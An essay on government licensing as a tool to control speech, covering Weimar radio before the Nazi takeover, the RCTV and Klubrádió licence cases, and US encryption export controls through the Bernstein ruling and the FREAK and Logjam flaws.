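ABC's stations stayed on the air while they fought the FCC, and a judge halted the agency's review about three months after they sued. RCTV, a Venezuelan television channel, and Klubrádió, a Hungarian radio station, lost their frequencies and won in international courts years later. The German state supervised radio so closely in the 1920s that when Hitler took office, no independent station remained that could have sued.

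### German radio before 1933

The German national government based its sole authority over radio on a telegraph law of 1892. In March 1924 a decree made it illegal to run a transmitter without the telegraph administration's permission. When companies applied for permission in 1922, before there were any programs, the Postal Ministry leaned toward a plan to play broadcasts in public halls, partly because a hall was easier to supervise than a receiver in someone's home. The Interior Ministry wanted the government to hold a majority in any company that made programs. The ministries discussed how to censor radio but did not ask whether the new constitution's freedom of the press might cover it.

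Regular broadcasting began in Berlin in October 1923, and within a year nine privately funded regional companies were on the air. The Postal Ministry kept the transmitters and held 51 percent of the votes in the companies' umbrella organization, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG).

In 1926 the government set out the conditions on which each company held its permission. The first was that radio serve no party. A company had to take its political news from an agency in which the national government held a majority, and had to broadcast any item marked as compulsory at once, unaltered and free of charge. It had to consult a committee of three government appointees on every political question in its schedule and wait for their answer. The authorities also had to approve the program director and could have him removed.

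These were literally license conditions, and they went much further than anything the FRC imposed in the same years. The government announced them openly, so they did not develop through gradual drift. Their defenders had serious reason to worry, because the republic was only a few years old and parties on both extremes wanted to overthrow it.

Most directors stayed out of trouble by avoiding politics, and from 1926 to 1928 German stations carried almost no political speeches. The leaders of the Reichstag, the national parliament, refused to let stations broadcast its debates because they feared that members would play to the audience at home. The only complete Reichstag speech broadcast in the Weimar period was Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's in February 1932.

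In practice, the views that counted as "no party" tended to be those of whoever appointed the committee. The Stuttgart company broadcast several fiery talks by an official of a farmers' organization with nationalist leanings. When the committee cut parts of them, the state government had some of the cut passages restored, partly for fear of angering farmers. Communists complained that nationalist speakers got on the air while they did not. From 1929 a Social Democratic interior minister, Carl Severing, loosened the rules and allowed more political talks. The national government also began to use radio to defend its own policies.

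Franz von Papen, a conservative, became chancellor in June 1932 and ten days later announced a reorganization of radio that officials had prepared before he took office. Its published aim was to free radio from party politics. But the guidelines his government issued in July told stations to hold to Christian belief and to "form and strengthen the political thinking and will of the listener" (translated by Kate Lacey; original in Fischer, *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters (July 1932)*). Papen had also promised the Nazis access to radio in return for tolerating his cabinet. Before elections, every party with enough seats, except the Communists, could now claim 25 minutes of airtime.

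In November Papen's government took the remaining private shares into public ownership. Commissioners answerable only to the national and state governments replaced the supervisory committees, and the news agency became part of the RRG. The government also got a daily slot for its own messages.

Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and called an election for March 5. He could use the radio stations without a new law. On February 3, Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, wrote in a diary he later published that the campaign would be easy because the party could now call on radio and the press. A week later, stations across the country carried Hitler's speech at the Berlin Sportpalast. In March, Goebbels became head of a new propaganda ministry and took over the RRG.

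The Nazis gained control of every German radio station through a single change of government, but they had to close the privately owned Communist and Social Democratic newspapers one at a time. This difference mattered most in the five weeks before the election. Private ownership would not have protected radio for long, since the Nazis shut those newspapers within weeks of taking office.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

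In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tried to measure how much radio affected the Nazi vote. Some districts had much better reception than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. The economists used each transmitter's location and power, and the surrounding terrain, to calculate how strong the signal should have been in each district. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception, adjusting for other differences between them. Radio programs went from opposing the Nazis to supporting them in early 1933, but the transmitters and terrain stayed the same, so the economists could make the same comparison before and after the change.

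Between 1929 and 1932, when political news on the radio favored the government, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. In the campaign for the March 1933 election, access to radio helped the Nazis instead. Later in the 1930s, radio propaganda also brought the party new members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Its effect depended on what listeners already believed, so anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history and backfired where it had little.

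The study's design is good, but strong signals were more common near big cities, which differed from the countryside in religion, work and politics. Statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Votes were also counted by district, so the study cannot show which listeners changed their minds. It estimates the difference in voting that radio caused between places with good and poor reception, and would miss any effect that spread to people without radios through newspapers or word of mouth.

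The Nazi share of the national vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, so radio slowed the party's growth in some places but came nowhere near stopping it. Radio was one of several reasons the share then rose from 33 percent in November 1932 to 44 percent in March 1933. Storm troopers were also beating opponents in the streets, and after the Reichstag fire on February 27 the police arrested thousands of Communists.

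Defenders of public supervision can fairly point out that government news did some good for the Weimar Republic when it was under attack. But the government could broadcast this news everywhere only because it controlled the stations. Weimar officials had worried about parties capturing a station but made no provision for a party capturing the government, and control of the stations passed to Hitler when he became chancellor.

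### RCTV

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) was Venezuela's oldest television channel and a harsh critic of President Hugo Chávez. Its broadcasting license, called a concession in Venezuela, ran out on May 27, 2007, and the government refused to renew it. A new state channel took over the frequency. Venezuela's Supreme Court also let the state channel use RCTV's transmitters and other equipment.

According to a Reuters report in Stabroek News, *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (2015), the government said that it needed the frequency for a public service channel and that RCTV had backed the coup of April 2002, in which Chávez lost power for two days. Either reason could be legitimate. Many countries reserve frequencies for public television, and RCTV had promoted the opposition's protests and given little coverage to the crowds that demanded Chávez's return.

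The two reasons require different procedures, though. Helping a coup is a crime, and a government would normally have to prove that charge against a broadcaster at trial. Because the license was expiring, the government could act on the accusation without one. Media Defence, a legal charity that intervened on the side of press freedom, calls the official reasons "various, often inconsistent" in *Inter-American Court to Hear Key Licensing Case*.

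Shareholders, executives and journalists of RCTV took the case to the Inter-American human rights system, which hears complaints against countries that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights. The Convention forbids governments to restrict speech indirectly, and gives the abuse of official control over radio frequencies as an example. In *Granier v. Venezuela*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 2015, Venezuela argued that the Convention protects human beings, not companies. The Court heard the case anyway, reasoning that the people behind a broadcaster can speak through it.

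The judges agreed with Venezuela that a broadcaster has no right to automatic license renewal and that making room for more voices on television is a legitimate aim. To decide whether this had been the government's real aim, they looked at what officials had said and when.

Since 2002, Chávez and his ministers had repeatedly linked the renewal of concessions to what the private channels broadcast. On December 28, 2006, Chávez told soldiers that there would be no new concession for RCTV, which he called a coup-mongering channel. The ministry issued its formal decision, with the explanation about public television, only at the end of March 2007. The concession of Venevisión, a rival with similar national reach, ended on the same day as RCTV's, and the government renewed it. Venevisión had also opposed Chávez in 2002 but had since toned down its coverage.

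The Court concluded that the stated purpose served only to make the decision look legal. It found that Venezuela had violated the right to free expression, discriminated against RCTV and denied it a fair procedure. The ruling is the clearest answer any court has given to the third question about a licensing case, which is what evidence connects the official's act to a hidden motive. The judges could answer it because Chávez had publicly announced his motive before his ministry gave a different one, much as Trump and Carr later did with ABC.

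The Court ordered Venezuela to restore RCTV's concession and return its equipment. Venezuela was then to hold an open and independent competition for the frequency. Bertoni notes in *Finally, Something New Under the Sun!* that RCTV was to broadcast again in the meantime.

Venezuela did not comply with the ruling. Days after it became public in September 2015, the constitutional chamber of the country's Supreme Court declared it unenforceable. In January 2013, Venezuela had told the Inter-American Commission, which investigates complaints before they reach the Court, that its constitution prevented it from following the Commission's recommendations. Its withdrawal from the Convention took effect in September 2013, and the case could continue only because the events predated the withdrawal. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who chaired the Human Rights Foundation, had predicted that the judgment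 might not put the channel back on the air and would matter mainly as a record for a future truth commission.

RCTV had also lost its cable outlet by then. Venezuelan cable companies dropped it in January 2010 after it failed to carry a speech by Chávez that the government required channels to show, although the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Regional court orders Venezuela to reinstate RCTV on the air* (2015) describes the channel as confined to cable and satellite since 2007.

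### Klubrádió

Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station, gave airtime to critics of Hungary's Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Its contract for the frequency 92.9 MHz ran for seven years from 2014 and allowed a five-year renewal. Orbán's party had nominated every member of the Media Council, the regulator that awards frequencies, and the council refused to renew the contract.

The council argued that Klubrádió had twice broken a rule requiring stations to report every month on whether they had met their programming quotas, such as the share of Hungarian music. Under the Hungarian media law, two such breaches counted as a "repeated infringement," which automatically ruled out renewal. A Budapest court upheld the refusal, and the station left the air in mid-February 2021. It has broadcast over the internet since then.

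The council then invited bids for the frequency. It rejected Klubrádió's bid as invalid because of errors in the program schedule and because the company's debts had exceeded its assets for five years, which in the council's view made it an unreliable operator.

The Hungarian council could choose whether to record a late report as an infringement, at a point when little seemed to be at stake. This discretion weakened the protection an automatic rule can give license holders by stopping officials from treating their friends more gently than their critics. Once the council had recorded two infringements, the penalty was automatic, and nobody had to weigh the loss of a station against a few late forms. The FCC has to weigh the penalty against the violations before it refuses a renewal.

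Klubrádió could not sue Hungary over this directly in the EU's Court of Justice, but the European Commission, which enforces EU law, could. The Commission sent Hungary a formal notice in June 2021 and a final warning that December, and in July 2022 decided to go to court. It called Hungary's actions "disproportionate and discriminatory." In April 2025 the Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, agreed that Hungary had wrongly kept the station off the air, Courthouse News reported.

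On February 26, 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld most of the Commission's complaints in case C-92/23. The court's *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. EU rules require governments to award frequencies by objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. A law is not proportionate if it ends a station's license over small formal breaches that the regulator has already punished and the station has already corrected. Hungary's law also wrongly barred stations in Klubrádió's position from applying for temporary permission to stay on the air.

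The judges were equally critical of the bidding. They found that the mistakes in Klubrádió's schedule were minor and that correcting them would not have changed the substance of the bid. The call for bids had not told Klubrádió that its net worth would be assessed. The council had also refused renewal long after the six-week period that EU rules allow for the decision, and had started the bidding too late to finish before the old license ended. The Court held that the refusals, taken together, violated the freedom of expression and information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

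None of this depended on a finding that the council wanted to silence a critic. Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) treats that motive as evident from how minor the grounds were. The inference is reasonable, given who had chosen the council and how few critical broadcasters were left, but the evidence of motive is weaker than in Venezuela's case. The EU judges could avoid the question of motive because they were asking whether the penalty fitted the offense. That test can restrain regulators who hide their motives as well as officials who are merely rigid.

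### Years off the air

Both stations won, but only after losing years of broadcasting:

| | RCTV | Klubrádió |
|---|---|---|
| Left the air | May 2007 | February 2021 |
| International proceedings began | February 2010 | June 2021 |
| Ruling | June 2015 | February 2026 |
| Time off the air at the ruling | 8 years | 5 years |
| What followed | Venezuela refused to comply | New bidding planned for early 2027 |

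RCTV's lawyers first spent almost three years in the Venezuelan courts. The Inter-American Commission then took three more years to bring the case before the Inter-American Court. In the Hungarian case, the European Commission opened proceedings within four months of the closure, but it exchanged letters with the government for another year, and the EU's Court of Justice then took about three years to rule.

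Because of the delay, Klubrádió lost listeners and could no longer get its contract extension back. If the council had renewed the contract in February 2021, the five-year extension would have run out in February 2026, around two weeks before the judgment established that the station should have had it.

American law avoids this problem by keeping a license in force during the dispute if the holder applied for renewal on time. Neither RCTV nor Klubrádió had that protection.

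The EU judgment required Hungary to end the violation but did not give Klubrádió its frequency back. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the station can ask Hungarian courts for a retrial and claim damages, and the Commission can go back to court to seek fines if Hungary does not comply. Klubrádió's Brussels correspondent, Arató, reported in *Brüsszel figyeli, hogyan tesz eleget a magyar kormány a Klubrádió ügyében* that nothing had happened four months after the ruling. By then Orbán was out of office, and a spokeswoman for the new government told the station that ministers had not yet discussed the case.

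On October 20, 2026, the Media Council's new chairman, Gábor Polyák, apologized to Klubrádió. Molnár (2026), in *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*, reports that Polyák did not think the station was automatically entitled to a frequency but invited it to compete for one. Budai (2026), in *Bocsánatot kért a Médiatanács a Klubrádiótól, pályázatot ígér*, reports that the station's president disagreed, arguing that Hungary will not have carried out the judgment if Klubrádió loses the competition.

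Each of them has a point. Klubrádió would be bidding for what was illegally taken from it, against rivals who had lost nothing. But if the council wrote the terms so that Klubrádió would win, it would be using a license to favor a station for political reasons, just as the old council was accused of using one to punish a station. The Inter-American Court had avoided this dilemma on paper by ordering Venezuela to restore the channel first and hold the competition afterward.

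In November Polyák said that the council was considering a call for bids for three Budapest frequencies and wanted a talk station on the first. Under his timetable, the call would open at the start of 2027 and the winner would be on the air around the middle of the year (Ancsy, 2026, *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*). Even if Klubrádió wins, it will by then have been without a frequency for more than six years.

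## American export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

For about a quarter of a century, American software companies needed a license to sell encryption software to foreigners. The government's reason was national security, because good encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. But most companies wanted to sell one version of a program everywhere, so the export rules also weakened the encryption in software that Americans bought. In the 1990s the Clinton administration went further and offered easier exports to companies that would help the police read encrypted messages.

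### Keys and how long they lasted

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and the recipient needs a key to unscramble it. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method can still try every possible key until one works. A key is made of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many, about 72 quadrillion.

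For most of the 1990s companies could fairly easily export encryption software with 40-bit keys, but not software using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method the government had adopted in 1976 for its own unclassified data.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security, an encryption company, published messages encrypted with keys of different lengths and offered prizes for breaking them. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy*, called exportable encryption "totally insecure." His computers tried about 28 million keys a second, according to the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 11 hours, and trying every 56-bit key would take about 82 years. But the 56-bit key did not last nearly that long:

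| Date | Key length | Time to find the key | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | Goldberg |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 13 days | Volunteers led from Zurich |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | About 140 days | Volunteers in the DESCHALL project |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | About 40 days | Volunteers in distributed.net |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours | A purpose-built machine |
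| January 1999 | 56 bits | About 22 hours | The same machine and distributed.net |

The volunteers lent spare processing time on thousands of ordinary computers. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, by members of the DESCHALL project, advised anyone relying on DES to switch to longer keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, then paid for a machine built only to test DES keys. It cost less than $250,000 and had 29 boards with 64 custom chips each, according to Rambus, which later bought the company that led the design. If it had worked at the same speed as in its DES search, and found the key after trying the same share of the possible keys, it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

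### How encryption became a munition

Until the 1970s encryption mostly protected military and diplomatic messages, and American law treated it as military equipment. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the president list munitions that required an export license. The State Department's list covered weapons and also software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy."

Civilians were starting to need encryption too. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it. This would let strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Academics were now publishing on a subject that few people had worked on outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks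 codes.

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its conferences might violate the munitions rules. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring scientists to get a license before sharing ideas about cryptography was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The State Department kept the rules but said in 1980 that they did not cover basic research, although a talk that disclosed encryption techniques to foreigners still needed approval.

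Officials had unusually wide discretion over exports on the munitions list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested, compares it with the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had 120 days to decide on an export on Commerce's list and needed specific grounds to refuse it, but they could refuse one on the munitions list as against the national interest, take as long as they liked and keep their reasons secret. Applicants could not challenge a munitions-list decision in court. The NSA, which benefited from weak foreign codes, judged how each encryption export would affect national security and so helped decide how strong exported encryption could be.

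Officials loosened the system in stages from 1983. They let companies sell strong encryption for bank transactions, and moved products that only checked a user's identity to the Commerce list.

### The 40-bit limit and software sold at home

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used 40-bit keys. A company then needed only one review, instead of permission for each customer or distributor. Officials also capped the public keys that protected the exchange of message keys at 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than message keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against them. The State Department described these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit length and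 thought it was probably a political compromise.

*Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* listed the administration's stated position that it would seek no law limiting domestic use of encryption. But the export rules had much the same effect as such a law, because American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and a second version of a program cost little to write but a good deal to manufacture, market and support.

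Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, sold a version with 128-bit keys in American stores and gave away a 40-bit version over the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the free version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew about it and made the effort. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States.

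The FBI agreed, telling the committee in December 1995 that export controls may have reduced the "speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption products sold at home. This shows that officials knew about the domestic effect, but not that they wanted it when they set the limit. The committee came closer to showing intent when it concluded, after talking to senior officials, that the controls were meant both to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products.

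Officials often influenced products without refusing a license. They told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Companies replied that they first discussed each product with the NSA, sometimes for much longer, and did not apply if they learned they would be refused. A company that dropped a feature after these discussions had no written refusal to complain about. Some companies, especially small ones without lawyers who knew the rules, left encryption out altogether. One company even removed features for checking users' identities, which it could have exported freely.

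Several companies would talk to the committee only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next license application. The NSA, by contrast, described its relations with industry as fairly harmonious.

The State Department also held up exports for reasons unrelated to encryption. An American bank wanted to use encryption at a branch in China, but the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The law allowed officials to consider foreign policy, but they made it harder for an American bank to protect its messages in order to punish the Chinese government.

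### Clipper, Lotus Notes and key recovery

In April 1993 the White House announced a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed its encryption method, which was secret and used an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the phones transmitted the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's permanent key could read it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would get the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

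Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the administration promised to make the phones easy to export. Companies selling equally strong encryption without escrow still faced the munitions rules. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. Few people outside the government bought the phones.

In August 1995 the administration turned to software, offering easier exports for 64-bit programs whose keys were "properly escrowed." IBM, which owned the office program Lotus Notes, negotiated its own arrangement a few months later. The IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) reports that IBM got permission to export 64-bit encryption in exchange for giving the government 24 bits of each key.

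The international edition of Lotus Notes encrypted 24 bits of each 64-bit key with a public key from the American government and attached the result to the encrypted data. The NSA could unlock those bits and would then have to search only the remaining 40, or 1.1 trillion possibilities. Anyone else had to search all 64 bits, about 17 million times as many possibilities. A foreign customer was therefore much safer from criminals than with 40-bit software, but no safer from the American government. Anyone who stole the government's private key would have had the same advantage as the NSA. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, announced the feature and said his company had been "desperate enough" to accept a short-term solution.

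In its broadest offer, made on October 1, 1996, the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing products with key recovery. Key recovery is a looser form of escrow in which a company or another outside party, instead of the government, can hold the key and must produce it on a lawful demand. Each permission lasted six months, and renewal depended on the company's progress with its plan. After the two years, 56-bit products without key recovery would lose the easier treatment.

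The government was using permission to export one product to influence the design of others. A 56-bit program was no more dangerous when the company exporting it had no plan to build key recovery into its next one. The Commerce Department presented the plan in the Federal Register (1996) as a way to make stronger encryption easier for Americans to use.

President Clinton carried out the plan by moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list in November 1996. Companies had wanted this change for years, but he left out much of what made the Commerce list attractive. Under his order, officials did not have to approve an export just because foreign companies already sold something similar. The new rules did not let companies appeal to a court. The order also added the Justice Department to the agencies that reviewed encryption licenses.

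The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called key recovery a "global government surveillance mechanism" without privacy safeguards in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996). The group opposed the policy, and the administration did intend to require legal authority for access. Still, by 1996 officials were using export licenses for something other than keeping codes from foreign armies. The controls had been meant from the start to help the government read foreign communications, so restricting exports to weak encryption fit their original purpose. Access for American police was a new purpose, and the Justice Department's new role is good evidence of it. The administration was fairly open about this. British ministers were considering key escrow in the same years.

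### The case for the controls

The government had serious arguments for the controls. In a statement to the court in Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, discussed below, a State Department official wrote that foreign armies had used encryption throughout history to hide their messages, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could do the same. The White House (1996) wrote that international criminal organizations could use exported products to threaten Americans at home and abroad. It also acknowledged that people needed encryption for legitimate privacy and that the encryption market mattered to the economy.

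How widely encryption was used mattered as well as how strong it was. According to the National Research Council, much American intelligence came from sorting through huge volumes of unencrypted messages for the interesting ones. If most of the world's traffic were encrypted, even weakly, this sorting would become far harder. By this reasoning, the government benefited whenever a company left encryption out of a popular program, even if spies and military officers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

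The committee noted that the major powers made their own encryption, which export controls could not affect. A survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company that opposed the policy, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found obvious mistakes. One British product accepted a key one character long. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average. But few foreign companies were building encryption into popular office software, and the committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to a "nontrivial" extent.

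Nobody knew how much the export controls had cost. The committee estimated the affected market at anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to tens of billions a year, because it could not tell how many customers had bought a product for its encryption or rejected one for lacking it.

The committee recommended relaxing the controls without ending them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and trusted foreign companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to supply unscrambled messages on a lawful request. It opposed any law against using encryption within the United States. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also opposed pushing key escrow aggressively, though it supported trials. The committee reasoned that businesses wanted spare keys for their stored files but had little use for a way to recover calls or messages in transit, so they would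 not voluntarily adopt one to help the police.

Officials had often said that they could not explain the policy without revealing secrets. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and saw classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy without seeing it.

The committee's technical forecast was too optimistic. It expected DES to be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade because it thought only very well-funded organizations could break it. It also assumed that computing speed doubled every year and a half, a rate at which DES's 16 extra bits should have added 24 years of protection. But chips designed only to test DES keys could test far more keys per dollar than ordinary computers, and two years after the committee reported, a civil liberties group broke DES in 56 hours.

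### Publishing code

The rules also applied to people who gave software away. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, for encrypting email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group in 1991, and copies spread abroad. In 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation into whether this was an illegal export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

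According to the National Research Council, officials reasoned that two copies of a good encryption program abroad threatened nobody, but 20 million might. The rules did not take the number of users into account, so officials could act only by treating the software as a munition. They also had no clear rule on what counted as an export over the internet. In 1994 the State Department told one lawyer that one acceptable way to post encryption software online was to change the file's name every few minutes and include a notice limiting it to users in the United States and Canada.

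Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several encryption programs. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which another program translates into a form a computer can run. The State Department let Karn export the book but not a disk containing the same code. Defenders of this decision could argue that a foreigner would have to type in the code from the book and might make mistakes. The committee took this argument seriously but still thought the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials took it this far. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

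Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. The judge assumed that code on a disk could be speech, but held that the government was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back after control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and the case never reached a final ruling.

### *Bernstein v. United States*

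Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions for programming a computer. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them, and its rules could count posting them online as export. It dropped the license requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

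Bernstein argued that the license was a prior restraint, the kind of permission to publish that England had stopped requiring in 1695. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and that December she struck down the State Department's rules. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, she struck down its new rules in August 1997. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended her order two weeks later so that the government could appeal.

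The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on May 6, 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations, because cryptographers use it to explain a method precisely and let others test it. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that a person has to translate the code first, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it is also useful. Otherwise, she wrote, the government could restrain ordinary speech once computers could respond to spoken commands.

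Finding that code was speech did not settle the case, because a government can sometimes require a license for speech. The Supreme Court had explained when in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a theater owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state censors. *Freedman* requires three safeguards:

1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court.
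3. The censor must go to court to stop the speech and must prove that it is unprotected.

The export rules failed the first test because they set no firm limit on how long a decision could take. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an internal appeal had to finish only "within a reasonable time." The rules failed the second test because they ruled out court review, so the judges did not need to consider the third.

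The rules also let officials refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests. Fletcher called this hardly any limit at all, and cited a Supreme Court decision that a "public interest" standard for licensing newspaper racks was just as empty. Congress had given the FCC the same standard, but the Supreme Court accepted it for broadcasters because frequencies were scarce. By Fletcher's reasoning, the power to refuse is harmful even if officials never abuse it, because applicants censor themselves. Fletcher pointed to the companies that had been afraid to criticize the export system.

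Fletcher's opinion does not help everyone who needs a license. It allows a person who needs a license for speech to challenge the system before applying, but it treats building permits differently. An official might withhold a permit for a new printing plant to punish a newspaper, but the newspaper has to wait until this happens and then prove it.

The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. Such a danger might have justified a restraint even without the safeguards. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mostly a tool and that Bernstein should not be able to get the rules struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw merit in the dissent and, as quoted by Internet Library, suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

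On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before that hearing, so the opinion binds no court. People still cite it, sometimes inaccurately. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the appeals court found object code unprotected, but Fletcher expressly left that question open. The question bears on whether an AI model's weights are speech.

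Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had meanwhile brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his class. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. A federal judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly performs a function and seldom communicates. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Its test was easier for the government to meet than Fletcher's. The government could still restrict code because of what it does if it showed that the danger was real and that the restriction fit it. Under Fletcher's approach, the rules would also have needed deadlines and a court hearing, however good the government's reason for them.

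### Why the controls ended in January 2000

From December 1998, companies could export 56-bit products after one review, without a key-recovery plan. On September 16, 1999, the White House announced it would lift most of the remaining limits, and the Commerce Department published the new rules on January 14, 2000. After a single technical review, a company could sell retail software with keys of any length in almost every country. Sales of more specialized products to foreign governments still needed a license, and the United States kept its embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

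The rules treated published source code even more leniently. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly without a review, provided they charged no royalty on products made from it and sent the Commerce Department a copy or the web address. This was close to a general permit, because officials learned where the code was but had no approval to withhold or delay. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules in 2002, but Patel dismissed the case as hypothetical the next year. In 2021 the department stopped requiring notice for most published code.

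The courts probably deserve most of the credit for the source code exemption. An appeals court had ruled against the government four months before the announcement. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that exporters could almost never get a judge to review a decision without making a constitutional claim. But the ruling covered only source code, and companies mostly sold object code, so it did not require the government to let Microsoft or Netscape export anything.

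Congress was a more direct threat to the rest of the controls. A bill by Representative Bob Goodlatte to free most encryption exports had more than 250 sponsors in 1999, well over half the House. It might have failed anyway, since two committees had rewritten it to suit the security agencies and the president could have vetoed it. The House never voted on it, because the administration's announcement gave the bill's supporters most of what they wanted. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and seeking support from the technology companies that had lobbied for the bill.

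Foreign competition strengthened their argument. In 1996 the committee had found few foreign rivals for mass-market software. By June 1999, a George Washington University survey had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that gave 128-bit protection to customers whose American browsers had weak encryption. By then, when the government refused an American company a license, the customer often bought strong encryption from somebody else.

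The public tests also ended the compromise that the committee had recommended, because after July 1998 officials could hardly offer 56 bits as adequate protection for businesses. Key recovery had found few buyers, and most other governments were unwilling to require it. The administration sought something in return, asking Congress in the same announcement for $80 million for an FBI center to help investigators deal with encryption. The change had several causes, but lobbying and the prospect of a vote in Congress probably mattered most for commercial software.

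### FREAK and Logjam, 2015

Web browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each secure connection. In the 1990s programmers added weak "export" options so that American servers could connect to the browsers that foreigners were allowed to have. The engineers who maintain the web's security standard dropped these options in 2006, but many companies left them in their software because removing them might cut off customers with old browsers.

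In March 2015 a team including researchers at INRIA, a French computer science institute, announced a flaw called FREAK. It let an attacker who could interfere with a connection make some modern browsers accept a 512-bit public key, the largest that officials had allowed in 1992, even though the browser had not asked for one. By then, breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computer time. More than a third of the web servers with trusted certificates still offered the export option, including the one for the NSA's public website.

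Two months later, many of the same researchers announced Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on an encryption key. Among the million most popular websites, it affected about 8 percent of those that offered secure connections. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, so most of the computation needed to attack one could be reused against the others.

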